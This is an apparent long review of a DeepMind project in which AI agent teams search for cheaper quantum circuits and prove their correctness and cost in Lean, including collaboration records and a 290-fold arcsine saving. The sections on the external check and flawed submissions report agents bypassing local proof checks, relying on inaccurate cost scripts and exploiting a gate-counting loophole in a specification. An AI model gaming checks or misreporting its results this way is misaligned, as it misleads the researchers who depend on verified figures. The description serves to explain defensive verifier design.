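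### Proving the cost

A correct program is of little use here unless its T-count is also certain. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an AI agent could fail to prove a gate count without making any mathematical mistake. Three CNOT gates can swap two qubits. An agent could prove that a circuit swaps them and then, as its proof of the gate count, show that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1. Lean would accept both proofs, but the second doesn't refer to the circuit.

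DeepMind's library avoids this by calculating resource use from the program itself, in either of two ways. For circuits, it counts how many times each of nine basic gates appears. The specification assigns each gate a weight, usually zero for Clifford gates. Measurements add nothing to the gate count. If a measurement result decides between two continuations, the library counts the one with the higher weighted total. The number of qubits is part of the circuit's type, so any ancilla must be declared.

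The other method computes an expected cost. Each command has a weight, which the library multiplies by the probability that the program reaches the command. For example, a specification can give a weight of 1 to each use of an oracle (a black box that answers one question about the data) and 0 to everything else. The expected cost of a loop is the sum over all its rounds, including those the program rarely reaches.

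The two methods can give very different results. Suppose each attempt of a repeat-until-success program uses w T gates and succeeds with probability ¾. Without a limit on attempts, the expected cost is

w(1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …) = 4w/3

If the same program is a circuit with at most five attempts, counting the branch with the highest T-count gives 5w. The specifications for DeepMind's three scientific simulations count this way, so their T-counts are upper bounds that hold for every run, but agents get no credit for a circuit that usually finishes early.

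A specification may also require a formula that bounds resource use, such as c·N^a for a problem of size N. Solutions are then ranked by the exponent a, and the constant c only breaks ties, because a smaller exponent always gives a smaller bound once N is large enough.

### A specification and its blanks

For each problem, researchers first write a specification, which is a Lean file containing definitions, the theorems that a solution has to prove, and the word `sorry` wherever the agents must supply something.

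One of the simulations concerns a molecule with 47 nuclei and 187 electrons that reacts to light. The researchers' definitions fix the charges and masses of these 234 particles, the grid on which their positions lie and the formula for their energy. Every particle has three coordinates of 8 bits each, for a total of 5,616 qubits. In outline, and in words instead of Lean code, the rest of the file asks for the following:

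```
ancillas:    a number of helper qubits              sorry
circuit:     a circuit on 5,616 + ancillas qubits   sorry
correctness: the circuit simulates 1 femtosecond
             of motion with an error of at most
             0.01, for every initial state          sorry
cost:        qubits × T gates is at most a
             stated number                          sorry
```

The agents can choose any number of ancillas and any circuit of Clifford gates, T gates and measurements. Both theorems refer to that one circuit. The agents may change the algorithm completely, and they don't have to explain how they found the answer.

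The error in the correctness theorem is the distance between the list of weights the circuit produces and the list for the exact result with every ancilla back at 0. A phase factor shared by all the weights doesn't count, because no measurement can detect it. If the distance is at most 0.01, the probabilities of any later measurement are correct to within one percentage point. Since the theorem is about the complete circuit of Clifford and T gates, the limit has to cover every approximation in it, including rotations built from T gates.

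### The external check

An agent that works on its own copy of the files can make a bad solution look good by weakening the theorem, changing a definition that the theorem relies on, adding a convenient axiom, switching off the kernel's check or reporting the wrong cost. Shirobokov and colleagues therefore grade solutions outside the agents' environment. A verifier puts each submission in a clean sandbox (an isolated copy of the software) and uses a Lean tool called Comparator to compare it with a frozen version of the specification.

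A submission must meet three requirements. Its theorems and every definition they depend on, directly or indirectly, must match the specification. Its proofs must be complete, with no remaining `sorry`, and use only Lean's three standard axioms. The cost theorem must yield the number the agents reported.

Lean's three standard axioms are ordinary assumptions of mathematics. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The second allows a proof to treat equivalent objects as one. The third, the axiom of choice, allows a proof to use an object from any nonempty collection without a method for finding it. A verified circuit can therefore contain parts that exist but that nobody has computed, such as the rotations in the light-driven molecule's circuit.

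Solutions must also pass this check before they enter the collection that the agent teams share, so a team can build on another team's circuit without reading its proof.

### Flawed submissions and loopholes

Shirobokov and colleagues divide the failures they saw into two kinds. Some submissions had broken proofs or relied on cost estimates from inaccurate scripts, and some of these had bypassed the agents' local Lean checks. The external verifier and criticism from other agent teams filtered them out.

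Other agents found loopholes in the specifications. One exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, which lowered the official count without improving the circuit. No proof checker can detect this, because the proof is valid and the flaw is in the specification. The researchers and teams closed such loopholes by revising the specification. The current specifications for the scientific simulations require every circuit to be written in Clifford and T gates, with each Toffoli gate expanded into those gates, which leaves much less room to manipulate how Toffoli gates are counted.

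The researchers foresaw another loophole in the simulation of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down medicines. There, the circuit must estimate the energy of a quantum state. After a measurement with outcome y, the estimate is

E_off + s·|cos(πy/2^b)|

where b is the number of qubits measured, and the agents choose b, E_off and s together with the circuit. If the specification had asked only for the lowest energy, an agent could have set s to 0 and E_off to the right answer. A circuit with no gates at all would then have passed.

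The specification instead requires one circuit to work for every energy level up to 0.1 hartree above the lowest (a hartree is the standard unit of energy in quantum chemistry), with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.001 hartree. A circuit that ignores its input cannot meet this requirement, because it gives the same estimates for every level. Those estimates would have to be within 0.001 hartree of both the bottom and the top of the range, which is possible only if the range is at most 0.002 hartree wide, and the actual range is 50 times that.

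### What people still have to trust

Lean can't check the physical model. For the light-driven molecule, the earlier study used as a baseline doesn't give the masses of the nuclei, so Shirobokov and colleagues calculated them from standard atomic masses. That is a sensible choice, but a wrong mass would have led to an equally valid proof about a slightly different molecule. The same is true of the grid and the formula for the energy at very short distances.

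The Lean specification measures error more strictly than the baseline study for this molecule, so in this respect the comparison favors the baseline. Both allow an error of 0.01, but the baseline study counts only the part of the output in which the ancillas are back at 0. Under the Lean measure, the baseline's published settings guarantee only that the error is at most about 0.041.

A specification can also be stricter than the application needs. This one requires the right answer for every initial state, including states that break the exchange symmetry of identical particles and so can't occur in nature. The researchers kept that requirement to match the baseline, although it rules out circuits that would be correct for every real molecule. The specification for the fusion simulation covers only states with the proper symmetry, and the best circuit for that simulation takes advantage of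 the restriction.

The cost rules treat Clifford gates and measurements as free and leave out the preparation of the initial state, as the baselines also do. For cytochrome P450, the specification covers one run from a perfect starting state, while a real experiment would need several runs from approximate ones. The proofs don't yet cover error-correcting codes or the physical layout of qubits, so a proved T-count doesn't establish the running time. The baseline costs come from conventional calculations, not from Lean, so each reported improvement compares a machine-checked cost with one that isn't.

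Zhang and colleagues measured how much a person would have to read to check a result in their own library, which similarly separates the statements that people review from the proofs that Lean checks. For Grover's search algorithm, a reader who already trusts the shared framework has to review about 80 lines, or 0.21% of the code. A reader who doesn't trust it has to review about 3,200 lines, or 8.4%. For a quantum attack on a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography, the figures are roughly 280 and 4,400 lines. The percentages slightly understate the effort, because the total includes library code that the theorem never uses, and a single line of physics can take longer to check than a page of routine definitions. But the line counts are well within what a careful specialist could read.

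### Other verification frameworks

Researchers had been proving quantum programs correct for years before language models could help, mostly with proof assistants other than Lean, such as Rocq (formerly Coq).

| System | Proof assistant | What it can verify | Resources with proved bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQIR | Rocq | Quantum circuits and, in its full version, branching on measurements | Gates and qubits |
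| CoqQ | Rocq | Quantum programs with branches and loops | None beyond the size of the register |
| QEDIA | Lean | Programs that combine quantum and ordinary variables | None beyond the size of the register |
| Lean-QuantumAlg | Lean | Complete algorithms, including repeated runs and ordinary processing | Gates, oracle calls, qubits, quantum running time, ordinary storage and operations |
| DeepMind's library | Lean | Programs that combine quantum and ordinary variables | Gates and qubits in the worst branch, or expected cost |

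Researchers had already used SQIR to prove together that a full implementation of Shor's factoring algorithm is correct and that its number of gates stays within a limit. That limit covers a single run of the quantum circuit, not the repeated runs the algorithm may need or the ordinary arithmetic that turns the measurements into factors.

QEDIA's logic is the closest to that of DeepMind's library. Both build on the work of Feng and Ying, and Ying also coauthored QEDIA. It supports several named quantum variables and arrays of qubits, while DeepMind's library has a single register, with support for multiple quantum variables left for later. Language-model agents wrote QEDIA's library and proofs under human supervision. Ren and colleagues used it to verify eleven known programs, including the quantum Fourier transform and parts of a simulation of interacting electrons, but they did not verify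 the programs' costs.

Lean-QuantumAlg, also from October 2026, accounts for resource use most strictly. Researchers first describe a Problem and an execution model, which lists the allowed operations. An agent then has to show that some Algorithm solves the Problem, and every guarantee about success, clean-up and resource use must refer to the same execution. This prevents an agent from proving the resource use of one circuit and the correctness of another, or from leaving resource-intensive post-processing out of the total.

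Lean-QuantumAlg also handles borrowed qubits, which may already be entangled with qubits outside the program. A borrowed qubit can appear correct when checked alone even if the program has destroyed that entanglement, so Lean-QuantumAlg checks the qubit and the outside system together. The ancillas in DeepMind's specifications all start at 0, so this problem doesn't arise.

Zhang and colleagues applied their framework to nine established quantum algorithms. DeepMind's project differs mainly in that its agents search for programs that meet the specification, and keep trying to prove lower resource counts. The wording of the specification therefore matters much more than it would in a single proof of a known algorithm.

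### Whether the statement means what its authors intended

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes a common objection to machine-checked mathematics, that the kernel checks proofs and not statements. *ProofStudio* (2026) distinguishes verification, which establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, from validation, which determines whether the statement captures the intended requirement. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) makes the same point about proofs written by AI.

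This problem occurs in practice. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists ways that automatic translation into Lean can change a claim, such as dropping an assumption, reversing an implication or proving a weaker conclusion. Zhang and colleagues mention an ambiguous problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that needed a second proof after people clarified its intended meaning.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, mainly ask whether a Lean proof confirms the written proof it supposedly translates. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put the argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change and returned a valid proof, although the written argument was still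 wrong.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one place, the written proof controls a function with four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, provided the theorem's statement was translated faithfully. They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in written mathematics is harder than deciding whether any given program will eventually stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do in general.

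Most of this criticism doesn't apply to DeepMind's circuits. The agents start from a formal problem, not a written proof, and the result is a circuit and its cost, neither of which depends on whether a written explanation matches the Lean code. The criticism does apply to the paper's explanations of how the circuits work and where the savings come from, because Lean hasn't checked those.

Shirobokov and colleagues answer that researchers check the specification itself by reviewing the physical model and the cost rules, and revise them if they find a loophole. This seems right to me as far as it goes. A few specialists reading one specification don't need a method that works for all of mathematics, so the comparison with the halting problem is weak here.

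Reviewers can still miss mistakes, as the Toffoli loophole shows. Searching for circuits that use few resources helps expose mistakes that make a problem too easy, because a circuit that uses suspiciously few gives reviewers a reason to check again. It doesn't help expose a wrong mass or sign that leaves resource use roughly the same.

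## How the agent teams worked and what their records show

DeepMind's specifications fix what a circuit must do but leave the method open, and the agents were organised almost as loosely. Shirobokov and colleagues had several teams of agents work on the same problem, gave them two ways to exchange results, and afterwards traced where each saving had come from. The records are good evidence that ideas moved between teams and ended up in the final circuits, but much weaker evidence that the teams needed each other to find those circuits.

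### Teams of any design

A researcher writes the specification and then launches a team with a general instruction to reduce the circuit's resource use. The prompt contains no ideas about the particular problem. The agents run on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model. They propose a circuit, try to prove in Lean that it is correct and uses fewer resources, read Lean's error messages, and try again.

Each researcher also decided how the team divided its work. The simplest set-up was a single agent that kept revising one candidate. In more complex teams, some agents designed subroutines, others analysed the errors from approximations, and others wrote the Lean proofs. Agents could reason in ordinary language, simulate circuits, run numerical optimisers and send jobs to remote computing clusters. They used rough resource estimates to help decide what to try next, but only figures that had passed the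 external verifier counted as results.

Only the specification, the verifier and the rules for sharing work were fixed. AlphaEvolve, by comparison, runs the same search loop on every problem. The looser arrangement let each researcher try whatever seemed promising, but it also meant the teams differed in several ways at once, so a team's success doesn't show which part of its design helped.

### The researchers' part

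People chose the problems, wrote the specifications and, once the agents had finished, worked out how the winning circuits function. Shirobokov and colleagues write that they put their knowledge of the subject into the specification and neither gave the agents ideas nor steered the research while it was under way. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026) that researchers also supervised the agents' progress. The accounts are compatible, since a person can watch a run without redirecting it.

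People did make decisions between runs, though. When agents exploited a loophole, researchers revised the specification. In the arcsine problem, they told the agents to continue in Lean with the best circuit from the kickmix search.

The wording of a specification can also determine whether a good idea will work. The largest saving in the fusion problem depends on the specification's restriction to electron states with the proper exchange symmetry. The photochemistry specification has no such restriction, so a circuit using the same trick would fail there. The fusion agents used the trick without being told to, but someone had to know that the restriction was physically legitimate and include it in the specification.

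The project had people who were unusually well qualified to make such decisions. Nicholas Rubin and Guang Hao Low, two of its 25 authors, were first authors on the earlier studies that provided the fusion and cytochrome P450 baselines. A group without that expertise could use the same software and still get worse results, because the agents can't improve anything that the specification holds fixed.

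### The wiki

The teams stored finished work in a shared wiki, a version-controlled set of files with one directory per problem. Each directory holds three kinds of material:

| Material | Check before it enters the wiki |
|---|---|
| The best solution so far | The external verifier compares it with the frozen specification |
| Reusable pieces of Lean proof | The verifier confirms that they compile against the shared library |
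| Notes on ideas, labelled verified, promising or dead end | Review only, with no formal proof required |

A new team can start from the best solution instead of the baseline. To replace that solution, a team normally has to lower the cost by at least 5%. Without a threshold, the other teams would have to adapt their work to a slightly different circuit after every small gain.

The 5% rule has one alternative. For problems with an established solution, an update can also enter the wiki if it makes the code at least 20% shorter and lowers the cost by any amount. Length matters because Lean solutions grow as teams add to them, and a long one takes more time to compile and may exceed the amount of text that an agent can process at once.

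The notes on dead ends save work when they give a concrete reason for the failure, such as a numerical counterexample or a Lean lemma. One team proved why a tempting shortcut couldn't work, and its note stopped two proposals from other teams. Teams also reused parts of unfinished proofs. One team proved helper lemmas, a second imported them, and a third reused them in its fusion circuit.

### The conferences

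Every four hours, the teams met on a shared forum to discuss unproved ideas. Agents asked questions, criticised each other's claims and suggested constructions for other teams to test. All the participating researchers' teams could join, whatever software they ran on.

The rules encouraged agents to reply directly to one another instead of posting status reports. Shirobokov and colleagues wanted to avoid the one-way broadcasting that they consider typical of unstructured message boards for agents. A claim or cost estimate from a conference did not count until a team had verified it and published it to the wiki.

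The photochemistry problem gives the clearest example of a useful conference idea. The baseline circuit moves the coordinates of two interacting particles into a fixed place and then back. At a conference, Team 1 proposed instead loading a copy of the coordinates into helper qubits, which measurement can clear with few T gates. Team 2 refined and proved the proposal. The change lowered the circuit's spacetime cost by 34%, the largest single drop in that problem. Another of the main improvements, a way to calculate 1/r without a large multiplication, grew out of a similar exchange.

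Seven teams worked on the photochemistry problem. After Team 1's first run, the lead passed between teams seven times, and the final circuit combines techniques from three teams. The lead changes are weak evidence of collaboration, since isolated teams competing with each other could also produce them. The combination of techniques is better evidence, because a team that had seen only its own work would have had to invent them all.

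### Credit for the savings

Shirobokov and colleagues also tried to measure how much each channel contributed. For the three scientific simulations, they classified every verified gain by where its new idea came from. On average, 61% of the reduction came from ideas within the team that proved the gain, 24% from conferences, and 15% from other teams' wiki entries or Lean files.

These are shares of the logarithm of the cost. The share of one step is

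log(cost before the step ÷ cost after it) ÷ log(cost at the start ÷ cost at the end)

Suppose one idea cuts a circuit's resource use from 100 units to 50, and another cuts it from 50 to 25. Subtraction would give the first idea twice as much credit, although each idea halves resource use. Using logarithms gives them equal credit. By this measure, the 34% drop in photochemistry accounts for about a fifth of that circuit's eightfold improvement over the baseline.

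The cross-team share varies widely between the problems. Shirobokov and colleagues give 13% for fusion and 63% for cytochrome P450. For the average to be 39%, the share for photochemistry must be about 41%.

| Simulation | Ideas from within the team | Ideas from other teams | Total saving over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 87% | 13% | 11.8-fold |
| Photochemistry | About 59% | About 41% | About 8-fold |
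| Cytochrome P450 | 37% | 63% | 2.5-fold |

Across the three problems, the share of the saving that came from exchange between teams fell as the total saving rose. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but these don't support the idea that more exchange leads to larger savings. The published average cross-team share of 39% weights the problems equally. Weighting them by the logarithm of their total savings would lower it to roughly a third.

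That recalculation is only approximate, because the shares don't cover the whole search. Shirobokov and colleagues started counting once both the wiki and the conferences were active. This is sensible for comparing the channels, but it leaves out gains made earlier, when teams had fewer opportunities to borrow. The shares also include every verified gain, even though teams later replaced some of the changes behind those gains, so they describe the route to the final circuit more than the circuit itself. For example, one visible drop in the fusion search, at iteration 49, came from a change that is absent from the final solution.

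The classification required judgement because a single proof often combines a team's own idea with something from the wiki and a comment from a conference. Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that they often couldn't separate the credit cleanly. Errors could go in either direction. A team that adds its own idea to another team's circuit gets credit for a within-team gain, although it might never have reached that point alone. A conference can get credit for an idea that the team proposing it might have proved without help a few hours later. The difference between 13% and 63% is probably too large to come from classification errors, but the difference between 24% for conferences and 15% for the wiki could.

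### One register from 288 to 213 qubits

The fusion circuit's subroutines share a register of helper qubits, which they return to 0 after use. Sharing saves qubits because the subroutines don't all need helpers at the same time. The register has to be large enough for the subroutine that needs the most, so making it smaller means finding and redesigning that subroutine, after which a different one may limit the register's size.

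Teams 2 and 3 took turns reducing this register, from 288 qubits to 231 over five successive wiki records, with suggestions and criticism from Team 1 at the conferences. Shirobokov and colleagues reproduce part of the discussion that took place between the first two records, spanning two conference sessions. Each post answers the one before it, so the agents were evidently responding to each other's arguments, though the published version is an edited excerpt.

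The register then grew again, to 246 qubits in a version of the circuit from early November, because the extra space let a team remove T gates. The whole circuit had about 4,360 qubits, so 15 more add only about 0.3%, and any larger percentage saving in T gates lowers the spacetime cost. In the latest version, the register is down to 213 qubits and the whole circuit to 4,338.

This well-documented exchange shows how teams built on each other's proofs, but it contributed little to the fusion circuit's overall saving. If the rest of the circuit had stayed the same size, going from 288 to 213 qubits would have reduced the total by less than 2%, whereas the spacetime cost fell almost twelvefold. The step from 288 to 231 would have saved only 1.3%, well short of the 5% normally needed for a new record. The wiki records in this sequence must therefore have included other improvements, unless the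 researchers had lowered the threshold.

### Missing comparisons

Shirobokov and colleagues conclude that their best solutions came from collaboration and not from any team working alone. This is a reasonable description of where the ideas came from. To show what collaboration achieved, they would need to give a single team the same problem and the same amount of computing, and their main text and appendices don't contain that comparison.

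A fair test would also include several teams that can't communicate. The best of seven independent searches will usually beat a single search, so only a comparison between connected and isolated teams could show how much the wiki and conferences add beyond the extra attempts. Each version would need several runs, because language models can take a different approach every time.

The study doesn't compare models either, so it doesn't show whether the agents' success depended mostly on Gemini 4 Carbon or whether an older model could have done nearly as well with the same Lean library and verifier. The Harvard and Anthropic study obtained strong results with a different model, but on other problems and with a simpler workflow, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the model's effect.

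Shirobokov and colleagues also don't say how much computing the searches used. Their progress chart for the fusion circuit counts iterations, each of which could take a few minutes or many hours. DeepMind did disclose how much hardware AlphaTensor-Quantum needed, which helped outside researchers judge when that method was worth using. Without a similar figure for the agent teams, nobody outside the project can tell whether a twofold saving took a few hours of computing or more than most universities could afford.

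These gaps don't affect the circuits' proved resource counts, which hold however the agents found the circuits. But they matter to anyone deciding whether to copy the workflow, because a laboratory with a fixed budget can't tell from these results whether to pay for seven teams and a forum or run one team seven times as long.

Shirobokov and colleagues have named a public code repository for their Lean library, the specifications and the verified solutions. With those files, other groups could give the same problems to a different model, or to a single team, and grade the answers by the same rules. Checking the credit shares would also require the wiki's full history and the complete conference transcripts, neither of which they promised to release.

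## The arcsin routine and its 290-fold saving

Shirobokov and colleagues report their largest saving on the smallest of their problems, a circuit that computes the arcsine of a number. They put its spacetime cost at 290 times less than that of the best published design, which dates from 2018. Nearly all of the saving comes from circuits that an ordinary computer can test.

### Turning a stored number into a weight

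Many quantum algorithms calculate a number y in a register of qubits and then need y as a weight in a superposition. They take an extra qubit in state |0⟩ and try to turn it into

√(1 − y²)|0⟩ + y|1⟩

Rotating the qubit by an angle θ gives cos θ|0⟩ + sin θ|1⟩, so θ has to be arcsin y for |1⟩ to have amplitude y. The circuit has to compute this angle as it runs, because y takes many values in superposition and each needs its own angle. Once a register holds θ in binary, each bit can switch a fixed rotation on or off.

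*Optimizing Quantum Circuits for Arithmetic* (Häner, Roetteler and Svore, 2018) gives several examples of algorithms that use the arcsine. The best known is HHL, a quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations, which has to divide each part of a state by a different number x. It calculates 1/x, then uses the arcsine to move the result into a weight. Quantum versions of rejection sampling and Metropolis sampling, two standard ways of drawing random samples, also use the arcsine to adjust weights.

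In DeepMind's specification, the input and output registers have 25 bits each: one for the sign, one before the binary point and 23 after it. For an input y, the circuit has to add arcsin y to any number b already in the output register and return every ancilla to 0. Neighbouring numbers differ by 2⁻²³, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, which gives 16,777,217 possible inputs from −1 to 1. The error for each may be at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, slightly more than the gap between neighbouring numbers. Rounding the answer to the nearest available number can alone cause an error almost half that large.

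The arcsine is hardest to compute near the ends of the input range, where its slope, 1/√(1 − y²), grows without limit. Between the input 1 and the next one below it, the arcsine changes by about 4,096 steps. A single polynomial would need a very high degree to follow both this steep section and the gentle curve in the middle.

### The new circuit

The circuit first uses symmetry. Since arcsin(−y) = −arcsin y, it works with |y| and corrects the sign later. It then splits off the linear part by writing

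arcsin|y| = |y| + r(|y|)

and approximates only the remainder r, which is tiny for small inputs (about 0.00017 when |y| is 0.1).

For the remainder, the circuit divides the range from 0 to 1 into 440 intervals and uses a different quadratic, A + Bt + Ct², on each one, where t is the input's position within the interval. The intervals narrow towards 1, with widths roughly proportional to their distance from it. This works because the arcsine near 1 is close to π/2 − √(2u), where u = 1 − |y|. If u is four times smaller, the square root is half as large but its curve has the same shape, so a quadratic fits an interval a quarter as wide with about half the error. The smallest nonzero u is 2⁻²³, so a limited number of intervals is enough. The circuit handles |y| = 1 separately.

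To find the right interval, the circuit counts the leading zeros of u in binary and uses controlled swaps to shift the bits left accordingly. When |y| is 0.999, for example, u is 0.001, which has nine zeros after the binary point. The shift produces t and a nine-bit interval number s. A lookup block turns s into the coefficients A, B and C, and then a squaring circuit and several adders add the quadratic's value to b. Measurement-based uncomputation erases the coefficients and other intermediate results. Finally, the circuit restores y by undoing the shift and the sign change.

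All the intermediate results fit into 50 ancillas, as many qubits as y and b occupy together, because the agents reused qubits several times. The circuit adds the 19 high bits of A to b and erases them before calculating t², which reuses some of their qubits. Later it erases C and t² to make room for the rest of B. The interval number needs only two ancillas of its own, because six of its bits are also the top bits of t and a seventh can replace a bit of |y| that the circuit can recalculate from s.

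### How much each stage of the search contributed

The agents began with kickmix circuits and then continued in Lean. They could have translated their early Lean circuits back to kickmix, but not the later ones.

| Circuit | Qubits | T gates | Spacetime cost | Saving over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from 2018 | 245 | 440,576 | 107,941,120 | – |
| Search with classical tests | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 | 217-fold |
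| Lean, still testable as kickmix | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 | 260-fold |
| Lean, beyond kickmix | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 | 292-fold |

Circuits that a classical computer can test can therefore provide about a 260-fold saving. The last stage reduced the remaining cost by 11%, bringing the total saving to 290-fold. On a logarithmic scale, as used for the agent teams' contributions, the first search accounts for 95% of the total saving, the second stage for 3% and the last for 2%.

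Shirobokov and colleagues give two different accounts of the middle of this history. In the main text, they credit the kickmix search with the circuit of 4,152 T gates and introduce Lean only for the final improvement. In Appendix F, they write that the kickmix search ended at 4,884 T gates and that agents working in Lean found the next circuit. The appendix is probably more reliable, since it gives figures for every stage. One of its tables labels the 4,152-gate circuit "Kickmix", but the label could refer to the circuit's gates rather than the search that found it.

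The difference affects how much of the saving to attribute to Lean. The work in Lean reduced the spacetime cost by 11% according to the main text and by 26% according to the appendix. Even the larger figure doesn't show that the second stage needed Lean, because a longer kickmix search might have found the same circuit.

Lean did add a complete guarantee. A classical tester can run all 16,777,217 values of y, but the output register can start with any of 2²⁵ values of b. The specification covers all 2⁵⁰ combinations of the two registers, about a million billion, and the proof holds for every one.

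### The inner-product block

The final improvement is in the coefficient lookup. Each bit of A, B or C is a fixed function of the interval number, and any such function can be written as an XOR of products, such as s₁s₄ ⊕ s₂s₃s₇ ⊕ s₅. Each product in the kickmix circuit needs an AND, which takes four T gates, but several coefficient bits can share a product.

The new block combines several products without storing them. For example, Shirobokov and colleagues report that it computes the coefficient bit a₁b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂ with six T gates, compared with eight for two ANDs. The phase-polynomial formulas give one way to reach six.

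A Hadamard gate first puts the coefficient qubit c into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. T gates then act on the XORs c⊕a₁, c⊕b₁, c⊕a₂ and c⊕b₂, and inverse T gates act on c⊕a₁⊕b₁ and c⊕a₂⊕b₂. A T gate on c⊕a₁ moves the phase of the c = 1 branch forward by an eighth of a turn relative to the other branch if a₁ is 0, and back by an eighth if a₁ is 1. In eighths of a turn, the six gates together produce a relative phase of

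2 − 4(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)

An inverse S gate removes the constant 2. The two branches then differ by half a turn if exactly one of the products is 1, and otherwise by zero or a full turn, which are equivalent. A second Hadamard gate makes the branches interfere, leaving c at 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, as required.

For r pairs, the block takes 2r + 2 T gates instead of 4r, so seven pairs need 16 instead of 28. The final circuit contains 41 of these blocks, each with two to seven pairs. They replace 262 ANDs, or 1,048 T gates, with 594 individual T gates. The difference of 454 is the whole saving, and it depends on counting four T gates for each AND. Clifford gates cancel the unwanted sign, dependent on s, that the blocks leave behind.

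Kickmix can't express the block because the first Hadamard gate turns one string of bits into two. Shirobokov and colleagues therefore describe the result as hard to verify outside Lean. That is true of the existing kickmix simulator but seems too strong in general, because the second Hadamard gate merges the two strings again, so the number of strings doesn't keep doubling from block to block. A simulator that could follow two strings at a time should be able to test the circuit. The arcsine is therefore a weak example of a problem where only a proof can verify the result, and the scientific simulations are much better examples.

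### The 2018 baseline

Häner and colleagues based their circuit on Cephes, a library of mathematical functions for ordinary computers. For inputs below 0.5, it uses a polynomial. For larger inputs, it applies the identity

arcsin x = π/2 − 2 arcsin √((1 − x)/2)

which moves the calculation back into the range where the polynomial works, but needs a square root.

The circuit computes the square root of a number z by finding 1/√z and multiplying it by z. It finds 1/√z by Newton's method, which improves a guess g by replacing it with g(1.5 − zg²/2). The first guess comes from a method made famous by the computer game Quake III Arena. With three Newton steps on 35-bit numbers, the square root takes 30 multiplications, including those that clear the intermediate results. Each multiplication needs 2,094 Toffoli gates. The new kickmix circuit uses 1,038 Toffoli gates in total, about half as many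 as one of these multiplications.

Part of the main idea behind the new circuit was available in 2018. Häner and colleagues also described a general method that divides a function's range into intervals, loads different polynomial coefficients for each, and evaluates all the polynomials with one shared circuit. They noted that using many intervals adds little overhead and allows polynomials of low degree. For the arcsine, though, they used a square root for inputs near 1. DeepMind's agents avoided the square root by making the intervals narrow enough.

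Shirobokov and colleagues price the baseline by adding its two largest parts, with four T gates per Toffoli gate:

| Part | Qubits | Toffoli gates | T gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 140 | 34,608 | 138,432 |
| Square root | 245 | 75,536 | 302,144 |
| Total used for the comparison | 245 | 110,144 | 440,576 |

They call the spacetime cost a lower bound because it leaves out the registers that persist between the two parts and the smaller steps that combine them. The baseline is also less accurate than the task requires, with a maximum error of about 10⁻⁶, eight times the new limit. The next setting that Häner and colleagues plotted uses 50 bits and four Newton steps. By their formulas, the square root alone would then need 400 qubits and two and a half times as many Toffoli gates. The omissions and the baseline's lower accuracy both suggest that 290 understates the saving over the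 2018 circuit.

The gate total looks too high, however. The square-root figure matches the 2018 formulas exactly, but the polynomial figure doesn't. For a degree-3 polynomial on 35-bit numbers, the formulas give 6,489 Toffoli gates, or 12,978 including the reverse calculation, instead of 34,608. The 2018 formula for the entire arcsine, including the steps that the lower bound leaves out, gives 91,240. Using that total with 245 qubits would reduce the saving to about 242-fold.

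The omitted qubits more than offset this. While the circuit calculates the square root, it must also store x, z and the result of the polynomial, which takes another 105 qubits. With 350 qubits and 91,240 Toffoli gates, the saving would be about 345-fold. So the published spacetime cost is probably a lower bound for the 2018 circuit, even though the published gate count isn't.

### A stronger baseline

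The baseline's age is the more serious weakness. Häner and colleagues called their square-root counts upper bounds, since the early Newton steps don't need full precision. Before making their comparisons, Shirobokov and colleagues updated the published baselines for two of the scientific simulations with later improvements, but they didn't update the arcsine baseline.

They also considered a design based on CORDIC, a method that builds up angles through repeated shifts and additions. When they ran its public code, the maximum error was 9 × 10⁻³, far too large for this task.

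In an appendix footnote, they also mention a recent circuit that calculates 1/√x. They write that it could reduce the number of gates for the square root by a factor of up to ten and the spacetime cost of the whole baseline by up to three. Their reference list and the circuit's size identify it as the starting circuit for the 1/√x benchmark of Khattar and colleagues. It appeared less than a month before DeepMind's paper, and five of its six authors also worked on that paper.

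Khattar and colleagues use the same basic method as the baseline but start with a much better guess. Their circuit removes pairs of leading zeros, so that every input falls between 1 and 4, and then computes the guess with a cubic polynomial. One Newton step then brings the relative error below 2⁻²⁴. The circuit would need some adapting because it takes whole numbers of up to 22 bits.

If the baseline needed a third of the resources, the 290-fold saving would fall to about 97-fold. Just replacing the square root's 75,536 Toffoli gates with 7,735, and the 245 qubits with 260, cuts the baseline's resource use by a factor of about 2.5 and leaves a saving of roughly 120-fold.

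An even more efficient square root circuit had been available for longer. Heavey (2025), in *Optimised T counts and active volume estimates*, used Gidney's method of erasing ANDs to reduce the T-count of several parts of the 2018 design. Heavey also replaced Newton's method with a circuit that finds the square root digit by digit, using additions and subtractions instead of long multiplications. That circuit improves on a 2017 design that Häner and colleagues had mentioned as an alternative to their own.

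For an n-bit input, Heavey gives 3n qubits and a T-count of 1.75n² + 17.5n + 14, counting seven T gates per Toffoli gate. A 35-bit square root needs a 70-bit input and therefore 1,402 Toffoli gates, or 2,804 with the reverse calculation, which is 27 times fewer than in DeepMind's baseline. Combining this square root with the 2018 formulas for everything else gives about 20,600 Toffoli gates and 280 qubits, which reduces the new circuit's saving to roughly 60-fold. This rough estimate keeps the old cubic polynomial, which may not be accurate enough for the new task. A more accurate polynomial would raise the baseline's gate count again, while Heavey's multiplications, which use fewer gates, would lower it.

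## Parallel search: a proof for lists of any large size

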